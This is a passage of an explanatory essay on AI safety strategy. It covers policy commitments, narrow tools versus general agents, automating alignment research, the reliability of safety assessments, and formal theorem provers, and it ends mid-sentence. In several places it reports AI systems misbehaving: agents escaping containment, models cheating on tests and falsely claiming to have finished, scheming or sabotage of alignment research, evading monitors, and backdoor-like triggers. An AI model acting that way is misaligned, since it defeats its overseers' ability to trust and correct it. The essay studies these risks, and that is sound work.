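The White House has relied on voluntary promises. The six companies on Stan's list have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Their agreement has no deadline for the auditors to finish. The government finalized a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Auditors may well catch dangerous mistakes, but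 these promises don't stop a company from building a general agent.

International efforts have produced talks but no limits on AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

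Bessent said the two presidents had at least agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so a country could honor it and still build AGI. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Pachocki reasons in much the same way, and the argument weighs against a mutual halt.

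Even the existing limits on chips are hard to enforce. At hearings in December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, about Nvidia chips that were diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Inspectors under a treaty would have to track chips much more reliably, including chips whose owners wanted to hide them.

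### Evidence that tools could hold off general agents

Without an enforceable ban, a strategy that relies only on narrow tools would have to work against rivals who use general agents. Researchers could test whether it does. One team would use the best general agents available to attack realistic copies of important systems, such as a hospital network. A second team would defend those copies with only people and narrow tools, and a third would defend identical copies with general agents. If the narrow tools did about as well as the agents, even as attackers improved with each generation, the strategy would look much stronger. If the second team's losses rose with every generation, the strategy's supporters would have to explain why they expect that trend to stop.

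Inspection needs a similar trial, in which a team with a real data center would try to hide a large training run and inspectors would try to find it before it finished. The organizers would count missed runs and false alarms, then repeat the exercise with a team that was secretly improving algorithms on a small cluster. If the inspectors succeeded in the first exercise but failed in the second, a treaty could control hardware for a while, but better software would steadily weaken that control.

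Whether a defensive tool prevents harm depends as much on timing as on the tool's skill. Researchers can measure how long rivals take to match a dangerous new ability and how long defenders take to install protection against it. If rivals catch up in six months and most hospitals need a year to install a fix, those hospitals are exposed for six months, even if the tool finds every flaw on the first day.

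These trials would not fully answer Yudkowsky, who expects some of the worst problems to appear only in systems more intelligent than any researchers can safely test. Good results would support relying on tools against agents not much stronger than those in the trials. The trials would also need to count confined general models separately from narrow systems, because a defense that uses confined general models still requires somebody to train them.

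## The case for directing AI at safety work, narrow or not

Some researchers think that what people use AI for matters more than whether it is narrow. A company can have the same general model help train its successor or investigate whether that successor would be safe. These researchers want as much AI labor as possible to go into protection, as early as possible. They would use a theorem prover or a general model, whichever does the job better.

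### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which then helps them build the next system. In the other, people use AI they can already control to prepare for a more capable system, and once they can use that system safely, they use it to prepare for the one after it. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

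He compares the most capable AI a developer has built, its "capability frontier", with the most capable AI it could build safely, its "safety range". If the frontier passes the edge of the range, people may lose control. AI labor can help in three ways:

- Safety progress widens the range. AI can run alignment experiments or make the rest of the world harder for a rogue AI to attack.
- Risk evaluation shows developers how close they are to the edge. AI can run tests on new models and forecast what they will be able to do.
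- Capability restraint holds the frontier back. AI could help rival governments find a deal, or inspect their data centers while protecting their privacy.

The capability loop has a built-in advantage over the safety loop because a better training method immediately produces a better AI researcher. A better alignment method only makes it safe to use a stronger researcher, which somebody still has to assign to safety work. Restraint in developing capabilities also slows the safety loop, because safety researchers have to keep working with existing models. Carlsmith worries that AI may be able to automate capabilities research long before it can do useful safety work, and that companies may invest too little in safety work.

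In principle, none of this requires general agents. Carlsmith counts non-agentic systems among the possible contributors, and he thinks many modest improvements could together achieve what Yudkowsky's single pivotal act is meant to. But he considers automated alignment research the most important use, and there AI would eventually do everything from proposing ideas to interpreting experiments. This would require a general model, and probably a general agent. Narrow tools could help with parts of his strategy, but the strategy doesn't depend on them.

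### The sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve all three factors radically but still can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A small prover like NanoProof clearly can't disempower anyone, but it also can't improve the three factors much. A thousand agents running a leading general model could contribute far more, but whether they are safe depends on how well people have secured everything the agents might attack. Better defenses therefore extend the sweet spot to more capable AI.

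If governments can slow AI development only for a limited time, they have a reason to do it during this period, when researchers would have powerful help from AI. Carlsmith doesn't consider this reason decisive, because an earlier pause might give governments practice that makes a later one easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust developers who race toward dangerous AI and promise to slow down at the last moment.

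The sweet spot may not exist, or developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. They may also fail to get useful work from the AI. A power-seeking model could work honestly on capabilities while sabotaging alignment research, and reviewers may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, which is one reason Carlsmith asks *Can we safely automate alignment research?* As Carlsmith understands them, MIRI's leaders would rather pause AI development long enough to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people solve alignment. He replies that a long global pause is also very hard to achieve, and that it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before seriously trying to use it. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI his strategy needs, but he writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

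The researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, asked whose frontier and range the scheme describes, since one developer's caution doesn't restrain another. Yudkowsky also stresses this point. Carlsmith agrees that it matters and says he left it out of the model for simplicity. Some of the safety loop's output, such as secure software or working treaties, therefore has to protect people from other developers' AI.

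### The order in which capabilities arrive

Individual tools are the subject of a paper published by the research organization Forethought. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, recommend speeding up three groups of applications:

- Epistemic applications help people see problems coming and judge what to do about them. Examples include forecasting systems and fact-checkers.
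- Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements and keep them. Negotiation software could search for deals that people would miss, and an AI inspector could verify a treaty without leaking secrets.
- Risk-targeted applications address one danger. They could automate alignment research, protect AI models from theft or stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous virus.

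They warn that coordination tools could also help a small clique hold on to power, or make an extortionist's threats more credible.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, since companies tend to build valuable products soon after they become possible. A fashionable product might arrive only weeks or months sooner, while a neglected one could arrive years sooner. They argue that even a small speedup can matter greatly if it means a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

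Suppose a developer will release a model on July 1, 2028 that can help an amateur disguise an order for a dangerous virus so that the companies that make synthetic DNA don't recognize it. A better screening program would catch such orders, but it won't be ready until October 1, and the companies will need two months to install it. For five months, anyone with the model could get a disguised order through. The table shows what funders could change by starting work on the program early.

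| What changes | Dangerous model released | Better screening in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | July 1 | December 1 | 5 months of exposure |
| Program ready 2 months sooner | July 1 | October 1 | 3 months of exposure |
| Program ready 6 months sooner | July 1 | June 1 | Protection in place 1 month early |
| Program ready 6 months sooner, and dangerous model 2 months sooner | May 1 | June 1 | 1 month of exposure |

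If the program arrives *s* months sooner and the same work brings the dangerous model forward by *k* months, the exposure lasts 5 − *s* + *k* months, or disappears if that number is zero or less. The third row shows the reversal that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope for. The second row shows no reversal, but the exposure is two months shorter. Funders could shorten it by almost as much by helping the companies prepare in advance, so that installation took days instead of two months.

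Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to get a tool into use sooner. Funders can collect training examples, devise an automatic measure of success, or build software that helps an existing model do the job. They can also persuade companies to reserve computing power for the tool and remove obstacles to its adoption. Some of this work will be obsolete when the next model appears, but may still be worthwhile if it helps during the critical months. In 2025 the two proposed that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications.

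### Differential development and defensive acceleration

The idea of speeding up defense is much older than AI. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named the modern version "differential technological development". He argued that governments probably can't prevent a commercially valuable technology forever, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for example, he argued for promoting vaccines and sensors and delaying biological weapons.

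Bostrom also included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. So the principle doesn't by itself favor narrow tools. Someone who expects superintelligence to be controllable can use the principle to argue for building general agents faster.

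It also demands a lot of foresight. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say in *Differential technology development* that people must be able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and conclude that both are sometimes possible. In the screening example, funders would need to know roughly what the dangerous model could do long before anyone released it.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, added the condition that defenses should work without giving a central authority more power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his version "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive without a strong central government. Buterin wants four kinds of defense: resilient physical infrastructure, protection from disease, secure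 computers, and tools such as fact-checking for disputes in which people disagree about who the attacker is.

Many of the technologies Buterin favors need little or no AI. An air filter removes a virus from a room whether a person or a superintelligence designed the virus, so the weakness of narrow AI matters less to d/acc than to a plan for automated research. Buterin is encouraged that societies cleaned up smog and began to repair the ozone layer. But people had decades to correct those problems, whereas Yudkowsky expects no second chance with AI.

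In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin said the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that if superintelligence is only a few years away, people can't build all these defenses in time, so they must also slow the danger. He responded with two proposals. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, giving them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability isn't enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed off every week. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army.

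Buterin calls both measures temporary because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Like Carlsmith, he now wants restraint so that there is more time to work on defense.

### Whether faster tools mean faster AI

Work on a protective tool could also bring the dangerous capability forward, as in the fourth row of the table, perhaps by attracting investors or producing methods that others can reuse. If it brought both forward equally, the exposure would begin sooner and last just as long.

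Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that the effect on the pace of AI progress varies from tool to tool. Negotiation software is peripheral to AI research, so it would affect the pace mainly by adding to the hype, and it might slow progress slightly by drawing talented people away from other work. They accept that automating one field of research could help automate others. In that case, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against any preparation society loses because AI in general arrives sooner.

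That test is sensible, but it is hardest to apply to automated alignment research, the use Carlsmith values most. Leike compared most empirical alignment work to ordinary machine-learning research, and an AI that can run one kind of experiment can usually run the other. A DNA-screening program, by contrast, has few uses beyond screening DNA. Speeding up narrow tools is therefore less likely to speed up general AI, which is an advantage regardless of whether the tools can escape control.

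The appendices also explain why the pair emphasize acceleration over delay. A group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, but if it stops working on a dangerous one, a competitor may do the work instead.

### Barak's objection

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) criticizes a plan in which a company would first build an AI that is expert in AI research, then have it solve alignment, and only then release safe AGI. The plan attracts people because research seems narrower than everything an AGI might do and seems to give attackers fewer openings. Barak doubts that research is so narrow, because an automated scientist would have to browse the web and import other people's software, and an attacker could tamper with either.

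He also expects no clear gap between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the widespread use of powerful agents, because AI improves unevenly and many companies put each new ability to use as soon as they can. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he expects other AI to be doing work in which mistakes could be disastrous. So far events have followed this pattern. In 2026 companies were already using general agents, some of which had escaped containment, while OpenAI was still trying to build its automated researcher.

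Barak's other reason is that no single insight will make AI safe. Safety will need many layers of protection, and some take years to install. In 1996, specialists knew that MD5, a widely used cryptographic function, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI scientist that discovered the weaknesses a decade sooner would have helped only if people had also replaced the function sooner.

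These objections are strong against waiting for an automated scientist but much weaker against Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who propose many tools and want people to prepare for them now. The objections apply partly to Carlsmith. He doesn't expect one brilliant idea to solve the problem, but his sweet spot would help little if powerful agents are already everywhere when it begins. He would reply that this makes restraint more urgent.

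Barak wants AI to do a growing share of safety research. He would always reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety, rather than putting safety first and products later. He doesn't say how high. If a company used 20% of its computing power for safety and the rest for capabilities, safety would keep up only if making each new model safe took no more than a quarter of the computing power needed to make it more capable. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the answer could change as models improve.

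### What would count as success

Suppose a general AI agent designs a cheap virus detector in 2029, and because of it, an outbreak of an engineered virus released in 2030 dies out within two months. Buterin would be pleased if the design was open and people used the detector by choice. He imagines a similar outcome in 2042, when filtered air, pocket testers and voluntary masks stop a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would also count the 2030 case as a success because the protection came before the attack, but they would want to know whether anyone's deliberate effort had made that happen.

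Carlsmith would consider the detector useful progress, but his test is whether people can keep each new AI within the safety range or hold off building it. Barak would ask how reliably the agent followed its instructions. He compares the task to aviation, which took decades to reduce fatal accidents to about one in 16 million flights. Aguirre would ask how the agent came to exist, because if it combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, his ban had already failed. Yudkowsky would expect a hostile superintelligence to find an attack that the detector couldn't stop.

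## Sorting safety tasks by how checkable, how broad and how autonomous they are

Proving a lemma and deciding whether to release a new model are both safety tasks, but an AI that is excellent at the first may be no help with the second. Such tasks differ in how much effort it takes to check a result, how much knowledge from different domains they need, and how long a system must act without direction. These three measures describe the work, unlike Aguirre's autonomy, generality and intelligence, which are properties of AI systems.

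### Three measures

A task is checkable if people or software can judge a result far more easily than they can produce it. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Factual recall is not checkable in this sense, because *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check answers, finds that the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver.

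Checking can also be harder than producing. According to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), writing code may be fairly easy, while showing that it has no security flaws can take a full audit or exhaustive formal verification. In the same paper's tests of AI systems that search the web, checking an answer usually took fewer steps than finding it, and the gap widened as the questions got harder. Research seems to show the opposite pattern. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the research tasks most worth delegating to AI are also the hardest to verify, because the checker has to reconstruct reasoning that a person who did the work would already understand. Both findings can be right, because a search question often has a short answer that a person can compare with a source, while a research result may depend on a long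 chain of inferences.

Slow feedback and dangerous tests also make a task harder to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verification as a function of how long feedback takes, how experienced the human checkers are, and what else those experts could earn. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute points to tasks that are "unsafe to verify". A drug developer can safely test a compound in a dish, but the result may not predict what happens in a patient. Giving the compound to patients is more informative but may kill them. The most direct test of an alignment method would be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Developers who want more profitable AI have safer options, such as training it on a simulated trading account before giving it a real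 one.

A task's breadth is the range of domains it requires knowledge of. Proving a lemma in algebra takes only mathematics, while judging whether a model could help a terrorist takes knowledge of biology, likely attackers, the model's training and the safeguards at companies that make DNA. No narrow system can make that judgment alone, though several might each do a part.

A task requires more autonomy the longer a system must choose its own steps before a person or an automatic check corrects it. The proof assistant Lean rejects an invalid proof step immediately, so a system that proves theorems in Lean needs little autonomy however long it runs. An agent that spends a month on a research question needs more, because it must decide which experiments to run, whether a surprising result is a bug, and when to give up.

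A narrow system is also easier to train when its results are easy to check. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes explains that AlphaZero could keep getting better at chess without new training data because its simulator can detect checkmate. Proof assistants provide the same kind of check in mathematics. He notes that no such perfect check exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or how to deploy AGI well.

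Even a perfect check leaves people to decide what they want. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the human effort on a new and hard-to-check task grows roughly as

(*ν* + *c*) × *E*,

where *E* is the size of the task, *ν* is the share of it that is new, and *c* is the cost of reviewing each unit of output. Suppose *ν* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3, so that people do work equal to half the task. Automatic checking could bring *c* down to zero, but people would still have to specify the new part, which is a fifth of the task.

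### Ten safety tasks

The ratings in this table are editorial judgments. They apply only to narrow systems in the strict sense, which excludes a confined general model such as the one inside CodeMender.

| Task | Cost of checking | Breadth | Autonomy | Could a narrow system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a lemma already stated in Lean | Very low: the kernel checks the proof | Low | Low | Yes |
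| Compare a DNA order with known dangerous sequences | Low: an expert can review any match | Low | Low | Yes |
| Find the parts of a network that respond to a given concept | Medium: researchers alter those parts and watch the output | Low | Low | Yes, if people can supply good examples of the concept |
| Find a software flaw and demonstrate an attack on it | Low: engineers run the attack on an isolated copy | Medium | Medium | Partly: familiar types of flaw |
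| Show that a program has no exploitable flaws | High: it takes an audit or a proof | Medium | Medium | Partly: it can help with the proof once people have written the specification |
| Run an alignment experiment that people have designed | Medium: other researchers rerun the code and inspect the data | Medium | Medium | Partly: routine steps |
| Forecast when a rival will have a dangerous capability | Low, but only after the event | High | Low | Partly: trends with plenty of past data |
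| Specify what an AI system must never do | Very high: no test is sure to reveal a missing requirement | High | Low | No |
| Direct a year of alignment research | Very high: the value of the work may stay unclear for years | High | High | No |
| Judge whether a new model is safe to deploy | Very high, and the most direct test is dangerous | High | Low | No |

A small change in a task can change its rating. If an attacker disguises a DNA order so that it matches no known sequence, the screener must predict what the unfamiliar DNA would do, and an expert may need laboratory work to check the prediction.

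Not all the tasks that narrow systems can't do require a general agent. Writing a specification and judging a model take broad knowledge, but people could ask a general model one question at a time and make the decisions themselves, much as Bengio intends with his Scientist AI. Of the ten tasks, only directing a year of research clearly requires long independent action, and people can do that too, though more slowly.

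### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, evaluators check whether a precise measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text or how rarely it cheats on a test. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions are less precise, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them, because experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. He counts much alignment research as normal science, including an experiment in which language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways.

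The third kind is "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements can last for generations. In alignment, he includes attempts to define agency, descriptions of dangers that nobody can yet test for, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

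Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can automate the testable work first and use it to improve how they evaluate the rest. Researchers could, for instance, leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. If they can, the same method of supervision might help people judge alignment research that they don't fully understand. He concedes that even an argument that an AI alignment researcher is safe would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

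Byrnes objected that the three categories are a distraction, and that Carlsmith should just have described a spectrum from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters. But he thought it important to understand what makes a result easy to verify, and named experiments and formal methods as two of the main causes.

Carlsmith's answer is useful because it suggests how to make a task easier to check. A new experiment may help if a claim is hard to evaluate because nobody has tested it, but more computing power probably won't help if people can't agree on what would count as a test. Byrnes adds in his review that scientists need good judgment to know which evidence to collect, so even experimental work involves decisions that no experiment has yet checked.

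How easy a task is to check also doesn't determine which kind of AI it needs. Engineers can confirm that a software attack works in minutes by running it, but finding the attack may require knowledge of several programming languages, a network protocol and the habits of the people who maintain the system. A narrow tool could fail to find the attack, even though a success would be easy to recognize.

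### Errors that nobody intends

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could lead a company to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

They examine a plan much like Carlsmith's safety loop. A company first confirms that its current agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective, and then uses them to study the next generation. At each step the company needs an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. The assessment must be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company gave each of a hundred models a 99% chance of not scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

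Some of the work behind an assessment is "crisp", a term the paper takes from Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. "Fuzzy" tasks lack such criteria, though people can still judge some of them reliably. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state a rule for recognizing one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy and also hard to supervise, because people make systematic errors when judging them.

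Bowkis and colleagues stress two such tasks. The first is judging how much substitute evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, reveals about a powerful AI, because researchers can't safely observe whether the AI itself would cause a disaster. The second is combining many results into one probability. A mistake in either task can spoil the assessment, whether a person or an AI makes it.

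Science often recovers from mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct their mistakes, because a company that trusts a mistaken assessment could deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

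The paper gives five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.
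- Copies of one agent share their training and are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.
- Agents can produce so many studies that reviewers have to hurry, and more studies leave more room for hidden connections between them.
- A solution for superintelligent AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

Existing models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, the paper reports, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The figures show that agents make errors under pressure, but they don't show whether those errors get past careful reviewers. To study this, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team tries to find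 them.

Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. In automated auditing, for example, one model tries to provoke bad behavior in another while a third judges the result. He expects his team to be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at human level, since alignment is their own field. He also says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of their time. But a decision that takes an hour can determine whether a year of experiments tested the right thing. Leike also admits that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

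A team that used only narrow tools would avoid some of these problems. Its software would provide proofs and measurements, and people would make the hard judgments, so nobody would have trained an agent to make those judgments look convincing. But the people could still share a mistaken assumption, and they would have far less help with everything else.

### When five tests are worth little more than one

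Correct studies can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. The case looks strong if the papers are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

A simpler example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company gives a misaligned model five tests, each of which has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If the tests are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

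0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes all of them miss. The probability becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.10,

which is more than 300 times as high. If the company thought beforehand that the model had a 30% chance of being misaligned, and a safe model always passes, five passes should reduce that chance to about 1 in 7,300 if the tests are independent. With the possible shared flaw, the chance is still about 1 in 24.

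More tests of the same type hardly help. If ten tests were independent, they would all miss the problem about once in ten million times, but the shared flaw keeps the probability that all of them miss it at 0.10, however many tests the company adds. Adding a single test that doesn't have the flaw, and misses 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, would cut that probability to about 0.02. A narrow tool that uses a quite different method could therefore add more to a safety assessment than a thousand further studies by the same agent.

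The company can't find the flaw by examining how often each test fails. Five tests that each miss 20% of misaligned models could all miss the same model 0.03% of the time or 10% of the time, depending on how their failures are related. Comparing the tests in pairs may not be enough either, because Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, yet together those two determine the third.

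The connections can also change suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do so, all of those studies become unreliable at once.

### Splitting a hard task into checkable parts

An obvious response is to break a hard judgment into pieces that people or tools can check. One example is the earlier question of whether a new agent will try to disable the software that monitors it. A prover can help verify the monitoring software. Engineers can check that the tests ran as described and count how often the agent interfered. Interpretability researchers can look for internal activity that differs between tests and ordinary use. Each piece is much easier to check than the original question, and narrow tools could do a good share of the work.

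Someone must still decide whether the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet after deployment, and how likely the results are to share a flaw. It is also hard to know whether the list of questions is complete. If a reviewer points out a missing danger, others can usually see that the objection is sound, but a reviewer who finds nothing missing has no comparable way to confirm that the list is complete.

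Debate is one of several methods AI safety researchers have developed for splitting tasks. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge may need to examine only the step on which they disagree. This works best for a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is valid. An overall safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and even correct probabilities give a wrong total if someone wrongly treats them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle this problem satisfactorily. They still consider splitting useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

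Work in some subjects may also be hard to divide into small tasks. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way. Experts who each understand one part might do better. A reader of Griffin's note imagined the mathematician Terence Tao vouching for the mathematics of an alignment scheme while engineers vouched for its design, but the reader wouldn't "bet the world on it". As with Aguirre's composite systems, people could approve every part without anyone understanding the whole.

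Another difficulty is that the judgments aren't always separate from the rest of the work. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that a model makes dozens of them while writing code, such as what to plot or which patterns deserve attention. A company that checked only the final decision would miss the others, and checking them all could take as long as doing the research.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically turn a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have to read and combine only a handful of papers instead of thousands. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. A high score would show that the studies preserved those conclusions, but they would also preserve any mistake that all the conclusions depended on.

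## What AI theorem provers can add to alignment theory

When alignment researchers can state a problem as a theorem, a proof assistant can check every step of an AI's proof, so people don't have to judge whether a convincing argument is correct. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will produce more research than people can review carefully, but checking a thousand new proofs mostly takes computer time. People still have to judge the definitions and assumptions. How much provers can add therefore depends on how much of the alignment problem researchers can express mathematically.

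### Propose, check, repair

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that connects a general language model to Lean. A mathematician supplies a Lean file that states a theorem and has the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" as a temporary stand-in for any missing proof. The simplest version of the system then repeats three steps:

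1. Propose: Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem and writes part of a proof, leaving "sorry" wherever it has a gap.
2. Check: Lean compiles the file and reports any errors.
3. Repair: Gemini reads the errors and edits the file. If gaps remain when a session ends, it adds a comment on what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.

The proof is finished when the file compiles without "sorry" and a validator confirms that the theorem itself hasn't changed.

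A fuller version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized prover, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. This version keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

One of its successes concerned sums of two numbers, the first written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only 0 and 1 in base 4. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether such sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* becomes. Gemini predicted that they don't and divided the argument into smaller claims. AlphaProof proved all but one. Gemini split that claim into simpler ones, and AlphaProof proved those too.

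Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the fuller version on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes what the team spent on the 344 problems the system failed to solve. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

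In many of the failures, the system moved the whole difficulty into one helper claim that slightly reworded the theorem. In others, it relied on "established" results that don't exist. A human reviewer might have missed either flaw in a long written argument, but Lean doesn't accept a proof as complete while any "sorry" remains.

### Why a mathematics AI may be a general model

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested different versions of the system on the nine solved Erdős problems to find out which parts mattered. The simplest version, with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean, solved all nine, although the fuller version was two to five times cheaper on two of them. AlphaProof alone solved none. The simplest version also solved none when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models.

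The comparison shows that the general model could solve the chosen problems without the specialist, which still needed the general model. A "mathematics AI" may therefore be a confined general model, like the one in CodeMender, with Lean as its checker. The comparison can't show which version would solve the most new problems, because the team chose ones that the fuller version had already solved.

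General models have also helped mathematicians who don't use Lean. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT in 2025 to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt and put the correct parts into the next prompt, doing by hand what Lean does in AlphaProof Nexus. After about 12 hours, he had a proof for a simplified version of the problem.

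In late 2026, the best mathematical help comes from general models. By August, one had contributed to a proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, a well-known problem about matrices. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the two mathematicians who wrote the proof credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding the lead they followed, but developed and verified the final argument themselves. The 1,000 Fable agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem also ran on a general model.

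### An alignment problem in mathematical form

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, has turned part of alignment into a problem about estimating averages. A developer wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the model on many inputs and count the failures, but a rare failure may never appear in the sample. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, a problem that no number of tests set in 2026 would reveal.

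ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that analyzes how the computation works can estimate it at least as well with the same effort.

A single artificial neuron shows the idea. Many neurons output their input *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(*x*, 0). If *x* follows the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the neuron's average output is

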